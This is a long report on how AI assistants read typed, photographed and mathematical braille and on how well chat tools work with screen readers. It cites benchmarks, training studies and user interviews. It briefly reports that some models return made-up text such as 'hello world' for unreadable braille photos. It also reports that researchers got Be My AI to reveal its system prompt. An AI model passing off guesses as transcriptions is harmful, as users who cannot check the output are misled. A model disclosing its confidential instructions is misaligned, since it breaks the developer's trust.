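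Zhang and colleagues could not see the companies' moderation decisions, and they describe the causes of the blank replies as hypotheses. Repeating the test could settle part of the question. Anthropic's programming interface reports whether a reply stopped at the token limit, so researchers could count those cases and then raise the limit. Until then, Opus's Grade 2 scores show what a user would have got from that set-up, but they probably understate how well the model can read.

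### Better scores in braille than in print

Opus did better on both sets of questions that require several facts when both the question and the answer were in Grade 1 braille than when they were in print. The gain on HotpotQA was small, from 40.0% to 42.3%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Opus got 46.7% right in print, 49.5% when only the question was in Grade 1, and 57.8% when the answer was too.

Opus seems to have reasoned more carefully in braille. It reasoned step by step on 97% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions in Grade 1 braille, but on 57% of those in print. Step-by-step reasoning helps with questions such as which of two people is older, because the model can write down both birth dates before comparing them. When the researchers told Opus to reason step by step in print, its score rose to 56.1%.

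Strict marking explains the remaining difference. The main score required an exact match, so a correct answer with a few extra words counted as wrong. When the researchers accepted any reply that contained the right answer, print with step-by-step reasoning scored higher than Grade 1 throughout (64.0% compared with 60.1%).

The ordinary print score is therefore too low a baseline for these questions. Opus scored 2.8 points higher on Grade 1 braille questions than on ordinary print, but 6.6 points lower than on print with step-by-step reasoning.

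### The limits of marking with liblouis

Using liblouis to mark answers makes the test easy to repeat, but liblouis makes mistakes. BANA's *Summary of Progress and Remaining Challenges in UEB Electronic Braille Translation*, last updated in April 2026, identifies braille-to-print translation as liblouis's weakest area. For example, liblouis turns the correct braille for "http://" into "httpcc//", because the cell for a colon can also mean "cc".

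Liblouis can also be too lenient. Braille does not allow contractions within numbers, so the sign for "st" becomes a fraction line after a digit, but Liblouis still accepts it as the end of "1st". A model could therefore lose marks for correct braille or gain them for braille that breaks the rules.

These faults probably had little effect on the arithmetic scores, since the answers are plain numbers. They could not have caused Opus's losses on Grade 2 questions with print answers, because marking those answers did not involve translating braille back into print. Liblouis also translated the questions into braille, but BANA considers it much better at this than at translating braille back, with the remaining errors mostly in proper nouns and less common words. The questions about named people contain many proper nouns, so a few may have had faulty braille that the expert reviewers missed.

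The same faults can affect an ordinary chat. The Liblouis project lists NVDA, JAWS and Orca among the screen readers that use its software. A person who types a web address in braille with one of these may send the model "httpcc//" without knowing it. A good model can probably guess what that means, but a wrongly converted name would be harder to correct. BrailleBench (Clemson) used a version of Liblouis older than the September 2026 release, which tidied up some Grade 2 abbreviations.

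### Training a model on braille

Models can learn braille from a fairly small amount of training data. In *BrailleLLM*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, to translate English and Chinese braille. They built three datasets of 11,000 examples each by converting text with existing software, and ten braille and AI specialists then corrected the errors.

The researchers' main idea was to change how the tokenizer handles braille. They made 6,000 common pieces of English braille into separate tokens and gave each one a starting embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model) based on its meaning. For example, the Grade 2 word `l1/` means "least", so they copied the embedding of "least" to the new token.

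Chinese braille spells out sounds, and one sound can correspond to many written characters. For a piece of braille *b* whose syllable matches *n* tokens in the model's vocabulary, the starting embedding was their average:

*e*(*b*) = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ) / *n*.

Training then adjusted all of these numbers so that the model could learn from context which character was right.

The head start helped most when there was little training material. With 3,000 examples, it raised the score for translating Chinese braille from 63.2 to 82.2 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a correct translation. With 10,000 examples, the gain was under six points. For English, the gain was about five points with 3,000 examples and one point with 10,000, so ordinary training accounted for most of the English score.

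The English examples included missing and extra dots, which people often produce when they write braille by hand. BrailleBench (Clemson) used only clean braille, so the models it tested might do worse on real notes than they did on the benchmark.

BrailleLLM scored 89.9 on English braille mixed with mathematics, compared with 48.1 for GPT-4 and 22.8 for Claude 3.5. The comparison favours BrailleLLM, which was trained on the same kind of material, and the two general models are now old. Huang and colleagues tested translation and questions about braille, not general knowledge or arithmetic. Their results show that a small model can learn to convert braille, but not that it would be a good assistant for someone who writes in braille.

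Research on Korean supports this. In *I'm Sorry, but I Can't Help with Braille*, Abdullah (2026) asked leading language models to translate between Korean and braille and found their output poor and unstable. T5-small, a tiny model by current standards, did much better after training on the same data. Abdullah attributes the failures to tokenizers poorly suited to braille and to models' weak grasp of how Korean and braille correspond.

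Korean also has a braille translation program, K-Braille, which a team at the university KAIST developed under a blind professor, Ka Hyun-wook. The team tested it on 17,943 sentences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *KAIST researchers develop next-generation Korean-Braille transcription program*. Its accuracy was 100 percent, according to the headline of Digital Today's *KAIST develops K-Braille braille translation engine, confirms 100 percent accuracy*. An assistant does not need to know braille itself if it can pass the text to a program like this.

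### Newer models and braille for other people

BrailleBench (Clemson) tested no models from OpenAI or Google, which made Be My AI's original model and Guided Vision, respectively. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. None of the studies here tested these two, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on typed braille. *Learning to Read Braille* (2026) tests a recent OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, but on photographs of braille. The newer models may well read Grade 2 better, and anyone with access to them can check, because the questions and conversion tools are public.

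BANA's board discussed AI in May 2026 and knew of no AI program that translated braille correctly. The minutes, BANA's *Spring 2026* (2026), record that some programs translated decently but got the formatting wrong, and that results varied from model to model. One member reported that programs often used outdated rules from the American code that UEB replaced. A model could pick up those rules if its training text includes decades of older material.

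The board was especially concerned about people who use AI to produce braille but do not know braille. Its members had noticed that sign companies increasingly do this. The sighted person who orders a braille sign usually cannot check it, just as a blind user cannot check an AI's answer about a photo of a tin. A blind visitor may be the first to discover a mistake, after the sign is on the wall.

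BANA recommends that a braille reader thoroughly review and correct anything that AI translates. Its board asked for a fact sheet on AI by August, but BANA's public list still did not include one in early December. For English, conventional software is the safer choice for now. BANA finds that Duxbury, a commercial translation program, makes very few contraction errors when translating to or from braille.

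## Can assistants read photographed and mathematical braille?

Claude Opus 4.8 solves arithmetic problems in typed Grade 1 braille nearly as well as in print, but it correctly transcribed only two of 215 photos of Grade 1 braille. Systems that can enlarge parts of a photo do much better, as do small models trained on images of braille. For mathematics, accuracy depends partly on which of two braille codes the formula uses.

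A blind person who reads braille can usually read a sign or label by touch, so the people who most need photographed braille transcribed are those who don't read it, such as teachers marking a blind pupil's work, relatives who find a note, and blind people who never learned braille. Transcription mistakes can still affect braille readers, for example when a teacher marks a pupil's correct answer wrong.

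### Dots the colour of the paper

Print is usually dark ink on a light page, and each letter has its own shape. Embossed braille is often the same colour as the paper, so the camera records only the highlights and shadows of the dots, which change with the light, the material and the angle of the phone.

To read braille in a photo, a model has to find every dot and work out which of the six positions in a cell it occupies. A single dot in the left column is the letter "a" in the top row, a comma in the middle row and an apostrophe in the bottom row. If the photo is upside down, the letter "n" looks like the Grade 2 sign for "the". The model also cuts the photo into squares, and when the braille is small, several dots may fall into one square and their exact positions may be lost.

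With Grade 2, as in typed braille, the model then has to work out from the context what each sign means.

### The second BrailleBench

In *Learning to Read Braille* (October 2026), Kartik Jangra, Atharva Gawane and colleagues tested models on 259 real images of braille. Their test has the same name as Clemson's test of typed braille, BrailleBench, so it is labelled BrailleBench (AI4Bharat) here, after their research group in India. The images came from books and the internet and show embossed pages, printed braille, signs and labels. Two people transcribed each image and checked each other's work.

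The main score is the share of images that a system transcribed exactly, so one wrong character makes the whole transcription wrong.

| System | Grade 1 (215 images) | Grade 2 (44 images) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models on their own** | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol High | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.0% | 11.4% |
| **Models with tools** | | |
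| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62.8% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 5.5) | 88.4% | 40.9% |
| **Systems built for braille** | | |
| Angelina Braille Reader | 3.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on artificial images | 87.0% | 61.4% |

Codex and Claude Code are programs that let a model run commands on a computer. For each photo, Claude Code typically cropped the image to one line or five to ten cells, enlarged the crop, and adjusted the contrast if the dots were still unclear. The tools never produced braille characters, so Opus 5.5 must have read the dots from the enlarged pictures itself. It needed one processed view for 119 of the images, but up to 62 tool calls for pages with several lines.

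This took about three minutes and cost about $0.58 per image. At that rate, a teacher with 30 photos would wait an hour and a half and pay about $17. Codex cost slightly less, at $0.51 per image.

The tools most clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol, whose Grade 1 score rose from 11.2% to 62.8%. Jangra and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5 without tools, so its score could come more from the model than from the cropping and enlarging.

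Qwen3.5-2B is a small open model with 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After training on artificial braille images, it came within three images of Claude Code on Grade 1 and beat it on Grade 2, using one request per photo. The researchers had looked at some of the test images when deciding how to make the artificial ones, which may have raised its scores. But it also transcribed 93.7% of 142 images from a separate Grade 1 children's book. Angelina, an older braille-recognition program, got none of those images exactly right.

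### "Hello world" on eight different photos

Many of the wrong transcriptions were ordinary English. GPT-5.6 Sol High gave "hello world" for eight unrelated Grade 1 images, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave "can" for 14. These look like guesses at what a short piece of braille might contain, much as models name a common product when they can't read a blurred tin. Someone who doesn't read braille can't tell such a guess from a correct transcription.

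A blank reply is safer, because the user knows to take another photo or ask someone. GPT-6.1 Sol left far more blanks than GPT-5.6 Sol High, but made far fewer serious mistakes:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol High, Grade 1 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grade 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol High, Grade 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 24 | 116 | 2 | 5 |
| More than half wrong | 166 | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| No transcription | 2 | 30 | 3 | 22 |

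(The remaining images had smaller errors or differences in formatting.)

GPT-6.1 Sol became safer on Grade 2 braille, though its 11.4% figure doesn't show this. It gave no transcription for half of the images, and the number with mostly wrong text fell from 31 to nine.

The more accurate systems make mistakes that are harder to spot. Claude Code read "mother's" as "men's" in one image, and in another it gave a sentence from a different page of the same book. The trained Qwen model once replaced "like to" with "cannot", which could reverse the meaning of a sentence. It also read "staff only" as "stabf only", but most people would notice that error and work out the correct words.

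### Short labels and long passages

The Grade 2 scores are much less certain than the Grade 1 scores because they come from only 44 images, so each image is worth 2.3 percentage points. The Grade 2 texts were also longer, averaging 72 characters compared with 12, which gives a system more chances to make a mistake.

For example, if a system gets 2.5% of characters wrong and the errors are unrelated, it transcribes a 12-character label perfectly 74% of the time (0.975¹²), but a 72-character passage only 16% of the time (0.975⁷²). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true difference is usually smaller. Still, length had a large effect even within Grade 1, where GPT-6.1 Sol got 73.7% of single words right but only 41.4% of longer texts when capitals and extra spaces were ignored.

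The error rate per character is a fairer comparison. The trained Qwen model's rate rose only from 2.5% in Grade 1 to 3.5% in Grade 2, so most of its fall in exact transcriptions probably came from the longer texts. Claude Code's rate rose from 1.9% to 25.2%. Longer texts alone would not cause that rise if it read each character equally well. It may have had trouble with contractions or with tracking its position on a crowded page.

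Strict marking also made Claude Code look worse on Grade 2. Nine of its 26 inexact transcriptions were wrong only in their spacing, such as "whenOscar" for "when Oscar". If spaces and capitals are ignored, Claude Code got 27 of the 44 right and the Qwen model got at least 30, so the Qwen model's lead may be as small as three images. But the Qwen model did better on long passages. With spacing errors counted as wrong, it got ten of the 20 Grade 2 texts with seven or more words right, and Claude Code got two.

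### From drawn braille to photographs

Real photos of braille are hard to collect for training because someone who reads braille has to transcribe each one. Artificial images are much easier to produce because a computer generates them from existing text, which serves as the transcription.

In 2025, Karamolegkou and colleagues turned ordinary sentences into images of braille and tested eight small models on them. Seven scored below 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct text, while Qwen2-VL scored 74. They also released 100,000 artificial images for training.

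Jangra and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on 99,000 of those images to find out whether this kind of training works on real braille. The model exactly transcribed 96% of the other 1,000, which were kept for testing. On real images, it got 3.3% of Grade 1 right (seven of 215) and none of Grade 2. Ignoring capitals and extra spaces raised the Grade 1 score only to 17.7%.

The model had probably learned features that the artificial images shared, such as regular spacing and similar dot sizes, which real photos do not reliably have. Testing the model on the same kind of image cannot reveal this problem.

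For their own training set, Jangra and colleagues made 276,717 images that varied much more. They changed the lighting, paper, perspective and blur, and based the size and spacing of the dots on measurements from real photographs that were not in the test. About half of the images were in Grade 2. In a quarter of them, the letters were in random order, so the model had to read every cell instead of guessing the next word.

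In a further experiment, training on 500,000 images with longer texts raised Qwen's score on the older artificial test from 41.7% to 63.1%, but lowered its score on the real images, with both grades combined, from 82.6% to 73.0%. A developer who looked only at the artificial test would have chosen the worse model for real labels and signs. Extra training on 15,000 images with short texts brought the real-image score back to 81.9%, so the length of the training texts seems to matter as well as how realistic the images look.

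### One formula in two codes

Ordinary braille has no room on the line for raised numbers or stacked fractions, so mathematics needs extra signs. The United States has two official codes for writing mathematics in braille. BANA's *Terminology* (2020) explains that technical material can use either UEB, which also covers ordinary text, or the Nemeth Code. Abraham Nemeth began work on his code in 1946, and it was first published in 1952, according to Microsoft's *Nemeth braille the first math linear format*.

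Here is x² + y² in both codes, written in Braille ASCII:

| Print | Nemeth | UEB |
|---|---|---|
| x | `x` | `x` |
| ² | `^2` | `;9#b` |
| + | `"+` | `"6` |
| y | `y` | `y` |
| ² | `^2` | `9#b` |
| Whole formula | `x^2"+y^2` | `x;9#b"6y9#b` |

In Nemeth, `^` marks the start of the exponent, and the quotation mark returns the text to the baseline before the plus sign. In UEB, `9` marks the exponent and `#b` is the number 2. The semicolon shows that the `9` has its Grade 1 meaning, because it could otherwise stand for the letters "in". The quotation mark is instead the first half of the plus sign.

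Nemeth digits use the same dot patterns as the letters a to j, moved down one row. *Key Points Lesson 15* (Rosenblum, 2017) explains that this lets a writer put numbers and letters side by side without confusing them. For example, 4a is `#4a` in Nemeth but needs an extra letter sign in UEB, where it is `#d;a`.

Nemeth is usually shorter, but it has more rules, and the meanings of its signs depend heavily on context. In BANA's *The Nemeth Braille Code for Mathematics and Science Notation* (2022), the fraction ½ is `?1/2#`, where `#` closes the fraction instead of starting a number. `x2` means x with a subscript 2, not x squared or x times 2. When a Nemeth formula appears in UEB text, signs before and after it mark the change of code. A model that misses these signs will apply the wrong rules to everything between them.

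Blind students may know one code and not the other. A survey published by the National Federation of the Blind covered 71 legally blind teenagers and 123 legally blind adults. About 70% of each group had been introduced to Nemeth. About 70% of the teenagers but only about a third of the adults had been introduced to UEB mathematics. Respondents also said too few of their teachers knew Nemeth, so a reliable translator could help teachers as well as students.

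### How well models translate formulas

Screen readers handle mathematics much less reliably than ordinary text. BANA reports that VoiceOver usually can't convert formulas that people type in braille, although since September 2025 the iPhone has had a braille calculator that accepts both codes. TalkBack didn't support mathematics when BANA last checked. An equation that a blind student types in braille may therefore reach the assistant garbled, as web addresses sometimes do.

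In *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics*, Groß, Soiffer and Soiffer (2026) tested whether language models could translate between braille and MathML, a standard way of storing formulas on web pages. They tried several techniques with leading commercial and open models. The best configuration, which used thousands of examples, reached 92% accuracy in each direction between Nemeth braille and MathML. Accuracy was lower in both directions for UEB.

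The researchers conclude that translation of technical braille is "nearing viability", with some caveats about the figures. An accuracy of 92% means about one formula in 12 is wrong. That may be good enough for a teacher who can check the result against the original exercise, but it is risky for an exam paper.

UEB may score lower partly because its Braille ASCII form looks less like print. The sum 329 + 5 = 334 is `#329+5 .k #334` in Nemeth and `#cbi"6#e "7 #ccd` in UEB. Nemeth's `x^2` is also the LaTeX for x², and LaTeX is a typesetting language common in scientific papers and probably in models' training data. This resemblance would help only if the models received the formulas in Braille ASCII.

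Marking could also affect the comparison. BANA's *Guidance on Transcribing Mathematics and Science in UEB* (2026) says several ways of using Grade 1 signs can be correct, because a writer can apply them to one symbol, a whole expression or a longer passage. A marking program that accepted only one version would count some correct UEB translations as errors.

The Clemson test does not help to compare the codes, because Zhang and colleagues put all of its mathematics into UEB.

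### Missing ability, or missing data and tools?

The evidence suggests that assistants struggle with photographed braille mainly because they lack training data and tools. Claude Opus 4.8 knows a good deal of typed braille, so its near-total failure on photos probably comes from trouble finding the dots. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on Grade 1 braille when it could process the image with tools. Some of that gain may have come from code it wrote and ran, but Claude Code did well without writing any.

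The strongest evidence that training data matters comes from Llama 3.2 11B. Jangra and colleagues used the same method to train it separately on the older artificial images and on their own. After training on the older images, it transcribed one of the 259 real images correctly. After training on the newer ones, it transcribed between 72% and 76% correctly, depending on a training setting, which shows that the model could learn the task.

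General models may also improve without special attention to braille. GPT-6.1 Sol's Grade 1 score was almost five times GPT-5.6 Sol High's, though the test can't show whether this came from better general vision or more braille in its training. Grade 2 is harder. Codex got none of those images right, even with its tools, and the best trained model failed on more than a third.

For formulas, an assistant could often use existing software instead of relying on its own knowledge. MathCAT, a free program described in *MathCAT and the future of MathML* (Soiffer, 2022), turns MathML into speech or braille (Nemeth or UEB). A Desmos translator converts between ordinary mathematical notation and either braille code as the user types.

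A teacher with a photo of a pupil's braille math homework would need a system that can read both the dots and the Nemeth code. The trained Qwen model is unlikely to be enough, because all of its training images used UEB.

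## Do replies and alt text work for screen-reader users?

An assistant's answer can be correct and still be hard to use by ear. Formatting that helps a sighted reader can be distracting when read aloud, the reply can be hard to find on the page, and its instructions may require the user to see the screen. Developers know how to fix most of these problems, and have fixed some since 2024. Alt text is harder to automate, because a good description depends on why someone used the picture, and the picture alone often doesn't show that.

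### One answer, read aloud

Suppose someone asks which of two savings accounts would earn more on £1,000 over two years. A model might write:

```
**Best choice:** Fixed ✅

| Account | Rate | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Easy access | 4% | £1,081.60 |
| Fixed | 5% | £1,102.50 |

$A = P(1 + r)^n$
```

The asterisks and bars belong to Markdown, a way of marking bold text, headings and tables with ordinary characters. The dollar signs enclose a formula in LaTeX. If the chat page converts these codes, a sighted user sees a bold phrase, a neat table and a printed formula. If it doesn't, a screen reader set to speak all punctuation produces roughly this:

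> Star star best choice colon star star fixed white heavy check mark. Bar account bar rate bar after 2 years bar. Bar dash dash dash bar dash dash dash bar dash dash dash bar. Bar easy access bar 4 percent bar 1,081 pounds 60 bar. Bar fixed bar 5 percent bar 1,102 pounds 50 bar. Dollar A equals P left paren 1 plus r right paren caret n dollar.

Here is the same answer written for listening:

> The fixed account earns more. After two years, £1,000 becomes £1,102.50 in the fixed account at 5%, and £1,081.60 in the easy-access account at 4%. You can check this by multiplying the balance by 1.05 for each year in the fixed account, or by 1.04 for each year in the easy-access one.

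The second version keeps the recommendation, both rates and both balances, and replaces the formula with a calculation that gives the same results.

Tables can help screen-reader users if the page turns the Markdown into a properly coded table. Users can then move from cell to cell and hear the column heading with each figure, which is much better than prose for comparing thirty accounts. Programs such as MathCAT can also speak a formula clearly if the page supplies it as MathML. The best format therefore depends on the app as well as the user, and a model often has no information about how the app will display its reply.

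### Formatting rules in the prompt

The developer of an app usually does know, and can give the model formatting rules before the user's first message. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, published a set of these instructions, called a system prompt, which they had persuaded Be My AI to reveal. It tells the model that it is assisting a blind person and forbids Markdown, LaTeX and titles. Each item in a list must go on a new line. If the user asks, the model must transcribe text word for word, and if it isn't sure of an answer, it must suggest calling a volunteer. (Another line allows descriptions of adult content.)

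A model can misquote its own instructions, and Be My Eyes may have changed them since. But the rules are an easy and sensible fix for the stars and bars in the example above, and any developer could copy them.

Rules that limit formatting suit short descriptions on a phone better than long answers on a computer. Without headings, a listener can't jump to the third part of a long reply. In a mathematics lesson, a ban on LaTeX may also remove the code the page needs to present a formula well in speech or braille.

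The rules also don't cover length, a common complaint about Be My AI. The researchers tested whether questions people had asked about similar photos could make the first description more relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro described 92 VizWiz photos using nearly the same prompt, with four of these questions added in one version. The model was not given the photographer's own question, but its description answered that question for 76.1% of the photos when it had the extra questions and 63.0% when it didn't.

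Three of the researchers judged the descriptions, so the test doesn't show whether the photographers would have agreed. The photos were probably also in Gemini's training data, which may have raised both scores.

### Finding the reply

Chatbot pages can make replies hard for screen-reader users to find and use. In 2024, Rudaiba Adnin and Maitraye Das interviewed and observed 19 blind people who used chatbots and Be My AI. Das reports in *From Practice to Perception* that the buttons for copying, regenerating and rating a reply had no labels. The pages also lacked headings, so some users pressed G, a screen-reader shortcut for the next image, to jump between their prompts and the replies.

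Because of the missing labels, many participants also didn't know that they could rate replies, and thought the tool learned by storing their prompts. Companies can use ratings to improve their models, so these users had less influence on what the models learned.

Access has improved since then. *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) reports interviews with 19 blind and low-vision screen-reader users, who described significant progress and tended to regard the remaining barriers as temporary. They still encountered unlabelled prompt fields and unclear buttons. One participant could hear an answer through JAWS, a Windows screen reader, but could not find it again to copy it. The researchers selected participants partly for how much they used AI, so the interviews probably missed people who had given up because of such barriers.

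Replies can also arrive without being announced. A screen reader normally speaks whatever the user moves to, so it stays silent when new text appears elsewhere on the page unless a developer has marked that part as a live region, which tells the screen reader to speak updates. Because chatbots show a reply a few words at a time, the screen reader may interrupt itself or skip lines as it speaks these updates.

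*Touching or Chatting* (2026) describes a chat page that avoids these problems. The researchers built it for a study of charts and refined it with a blind co-author. Live regions make the screen reader announce that the AI is thinking and then read out the reply. User and assistant messages have headings at different levels, so a user can jump to the latest answer with a keystroke. Hidden labels, "You said" and "Assistant said", identify the speaker without changing what sighted people see. Developers can do all of this with standard web code and don't need a better model.

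Even AI companies' tools for programmers often lack accessibility features. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) collected 600 public reports of accessibility problems with GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenCode. It included a report only if three AI models all classified it as relevant, and a manual check of 50 of these reports found that 47 were relevant.

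The largest group, 262 reports, concerned screen readers and other assistive technology. One user of NVDA, a free Windows screen reader, had to go through the chat line by line to reach the last response. A VoiceOver user could not tell when a reply was complete, so they kept copying the output into a text editor and listening for changes. Another 305 reports concerned colours, contrast, text size and layout, which matter more to people with low vision. For one person who used very large type, the text at the top of the window left little room for the conversation.

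These counts can't show which tool is the most accessible, because they also depend on who files reports. Five people wrote 44% of the Copilot reports, for example, which may mean that a few dedicated testers were at work. The companies' responses are a little easier to compare:

| Tool | Reports closed | Reports with a comment from a maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | about 87% | 66.4% |
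| Claude Code | about 87% | 4.2% |
| OpenCode | 84.2% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 33.8% | 2.8% |

Copilot and Claude Code had almost the same closure rate, but automated accounts closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports. A closed report doesn't mean anyone fixed the problem. The barriers also affect which model people can use. One NVDA user preferred Cursor's AI but had to use Copilot because it was more accessible.

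Shops' customer-service chatbots can have the same faults. *Designing AI for Real Users* (2026) lists unlabelled controls and messages that screen readers don't announce among the common barriers in these chatbots. If the chatbot is the only way to request a refund, a customer who can't operate it may lose the money.

### Instructions that assume sight

Blind people often ask an assistant how to do something on a computer, and the reply may describe a screen they can't see. For *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who regularly used both AI tools and accessibility forums for this kind of help. In one example, when a user said they were blind and asked for screen-reader-friendly steps for sharing an Excel document, ChatGPT told them to "click the green button".

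Replies that don't mention colour can fail in the same way. "Click here" and "navigate to that" mean little without a picture, so a listener needs the exact name of the button or a keyboard shortcut. Some replies put three actions in one sentence. One participant said by the time they had finished the first, they had forgotten the others and had to go back. Several participants had asked for short, numbered steps and still received paragraphs.

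Blind people take longer to find out that an instruction is wrong. If an assistant invents a menu item, a sighted user can often see immediately that it isn't there. A screen-reader user may have to go through the whole menu, and then wonder whether they missed it. One participant asked about JAWS and got steps for VoiceOver, apparently left over from an earlier chat about an iPhone. The participant searched the menus repeatedly before realising what had happened.

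Guesses can also do damage. One participant refused to follow advice to reset a program because it could wipe out accessibility settings that would take a long time to restore. Sighted people who lose their settings can usually still see the screen while they restore them.

Half the participants complained that they had to describe their set-up in every new chat, including their screen reader and its version, operating system and browser. If they forgot to mention Windows, they might get instructions for a Mac. ChatGPT can remember such details, but participants found the feature hard to set up, and one didn't have it in their version.

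### What changes when a user mentions blindness

Disclosing blindness to an assistant can improve its replies, but the user may have to do it repeatedly. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults, including five who were blind or had low vision. Many told assistants what they needed without naming a condition. One blind participant, for example, would say that they used a screen reader and wanted no unnecessary asterisks, repeating this in each new conversation because they didn't want the company to store it.

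Another blind participant had no such choice, because the free version of ChatGPT they used "always forgets". Their smart speaker also kept explaining what was on television in visual terms. A third participant had turned memory on but still stated their needs in every prompt, because they had learned not to assume that the assistant would account for them. Memory had also led the assistant to mix up the participant's details with a client's.

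Some of the study's worst examples came from people who were not blind. One participant cannot stand and had named their condition, but an assistant still warned them not to stand up too quickly. Another, who has multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder, asked about suitable jobs and was advised to get better at handling criticism. Blind users might get similarly generic and ableist advice, but three of the five blind or low-vision participants reported no disability-related failures. Das did find such failures in the 2024 study, in which chatbots expressed pity for blind users or praised a blind person as courageous.

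A larger test suggests that mentioning a disability can also make answers less technical. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 500 questions, many at university level. They compared each answer with the answers the same model gave when the question followed one of 26 statements or earlier messages about disability, including "I am blind and use a screen reader". This produced 65,000 pairs.

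A model explained the Higgs boson with equations and the argument behind them. When the prompt also said that the user was blind, the same model left out nearly all of the mathematics and described an "invisible medium" and a "ripple". Being blind doesn't make someone want less physics, and the user had not asked for a simpler answer.

The size of the overall effect is much less certain, because of how the researchers measured it. Their main score for lost content runs from 0 to 1:

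score = 0.45 × lost notation + 0.30 × lost sentences + 0.15 × lost technical terms + 0.10 × lost reasoning words.

"Lost notation" measures how much the density of LaTeX, Greek letters and units falls. If a model wrote every formula in words for a screen reader and spelled out the units, this part of the score could reach 1 even if the answer kept every step. The answer would then score at least 0.45 overall, worse than the study's average of 0.34. A model that followed Be My AI's ban on LaTeX could therefore appear to be talking down to the user.

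Lost notation contributed only about 0.11 of the average, though, while lost sentences contributed about 0.21. A sentence counted as lost if a small language model judged that nothing in the other answer was similar enough in meaning. The score would be above zero even if the disability statement had no effect, because two answers to the same question always differ somewhat and the score counts losses without offsetting them with gains. Comparing two answers written without the statement would show how much of the 0.34 is ordinary variation.

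Reformatting can't explain everything, because art, where answers contain few formulas, had the third-highest score of the ten subjects, after physics and mathematics. People who knew the subjects also preferred the answers given without a disability statement. But only four of the 26 statements and messages concerned vision, so the average is weak evidence of how much blind users lose. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend changing the format and keeping the content. A user can ask for both by requesting formulas in words with every step included.

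### Coding without seeing the result

Coding assistants let blind people make software for sighted users, but the assistant may not tell them when the result looks wrong. In Lamb and Yosef's example, a blind developer did not learn that letters were cut off until demonstrating an accessibility tool for GitHub, although the AI had the visual information all along.

Many coding assistants work mainly from the code, which can look reasonable even if it draws text too tall for its box. To notice the problem, the assistant needs a screenshot of the running program and a reason to look for faults. A blind developer could ask it to take a screenshot after every change and report anything cut off, overlapping or hard to read. Ideally, the assistant would do this unasked, since a developer who can't see the fault has no reason to ask about it.

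Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era*, followed 16 screen-reader users who tried GitHub Copilot on a set task and then used it in their own work for two weeks. Building user interfaces was the most common use they reported, although many had found such work difficult before. One backend developer turned users' complaints into prompts, gave Copilot screenshots to check, reviewed the code and then asked a sighted colleague to look at the result. The interfaces were usable but visually basic. Another participant wanted to build an interface from a picture but gave up after Copilot repeatedly replied that it couldn't handle images.

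In the set task, participants spent more time reviewing the AI's output than on anything else, an average of 11.7 minutes out of about 38 minutes of their own programming effort. They became more cautious with experience. During the task, they most often used the mode in which Copilot edits files and runs commands by itself. Two weeks later, more of them frequently used the mode that only answers questions, partly because they wanted to control what changed.

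Assistants have become more capable since then, and people with no programming background now use them. AccessWorld's *DIY Accessibility* (2026) is about building accessible software with AI, and its writer has essentially no coding knowledge. Claude and Codex are the tools the writer most often sees BLV people use for this. Double Tap's *Vibe Coding with AI* describes how its presenter Steven Scott made an NVDA add-on and a script that makes an audio program work better with VoiceOver. In Double Tap's *Earshot and Beyond*, Michael Babcock discusses building podcast tools with AI.

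Many of these projects avoid the problem of the cut-off letters. An NVDA add-on is for people who listen to their computers, so a blind developer can test nearly everything that matters to its users. The risk is greater when the same person builds a website for an employer, because sighted customers will notice faults that the developer can't.

### One photo, two descriptions

An omission in alt text can be harder to define, because the same detail may be essential on one page and useless on another. Suppose a photo shows a woman in a yellow raincoat at a small protest outside a library. A shop that sells the coat and a newspaper could both use it:

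| Page | Alt text |
|---|---|
| Shop | Yellow hip-length raincoat with a hood, zip front and two flap pockets, worn loose by a slim woman. |
| News story | One of about a dozen protesters outside a library holds a sign reading "Keep it open". |

Both descriptions are accurate, but swapping them would make both useless. A model needs more than the photo to choose the right one. For a newspaper, it needs the article as well as the type of publication, because the number of protesters matters more if the story is about poor turnout.

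The descriptions follow what 28 blind and low-vision people told Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) in interviews for *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*. The researchers asked about pictures on seven kinds of website and app, and had many participants show how they used their phones. For clothes, participants wanted the colour first, then details such as sleeves, pockets and fit, including the model's body shape. For second-hand goods, one person wanted to hear about scratches and dents. For news photos, participants wanted to know why the editor had chosen the picture, who was in it and what was happening. On an employer's website, they wanted to know whether the staff looked miserable.

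The study's title comes from a participant's complaint about a Facebook image description that listed only a person, shoes and trees. Today's models would usually write a full sentence, but it can still leave out what the reader wants to know. Some participants wanted no description of purely decorative pictures, since every description takes time to hear.

### Race, gender and disability

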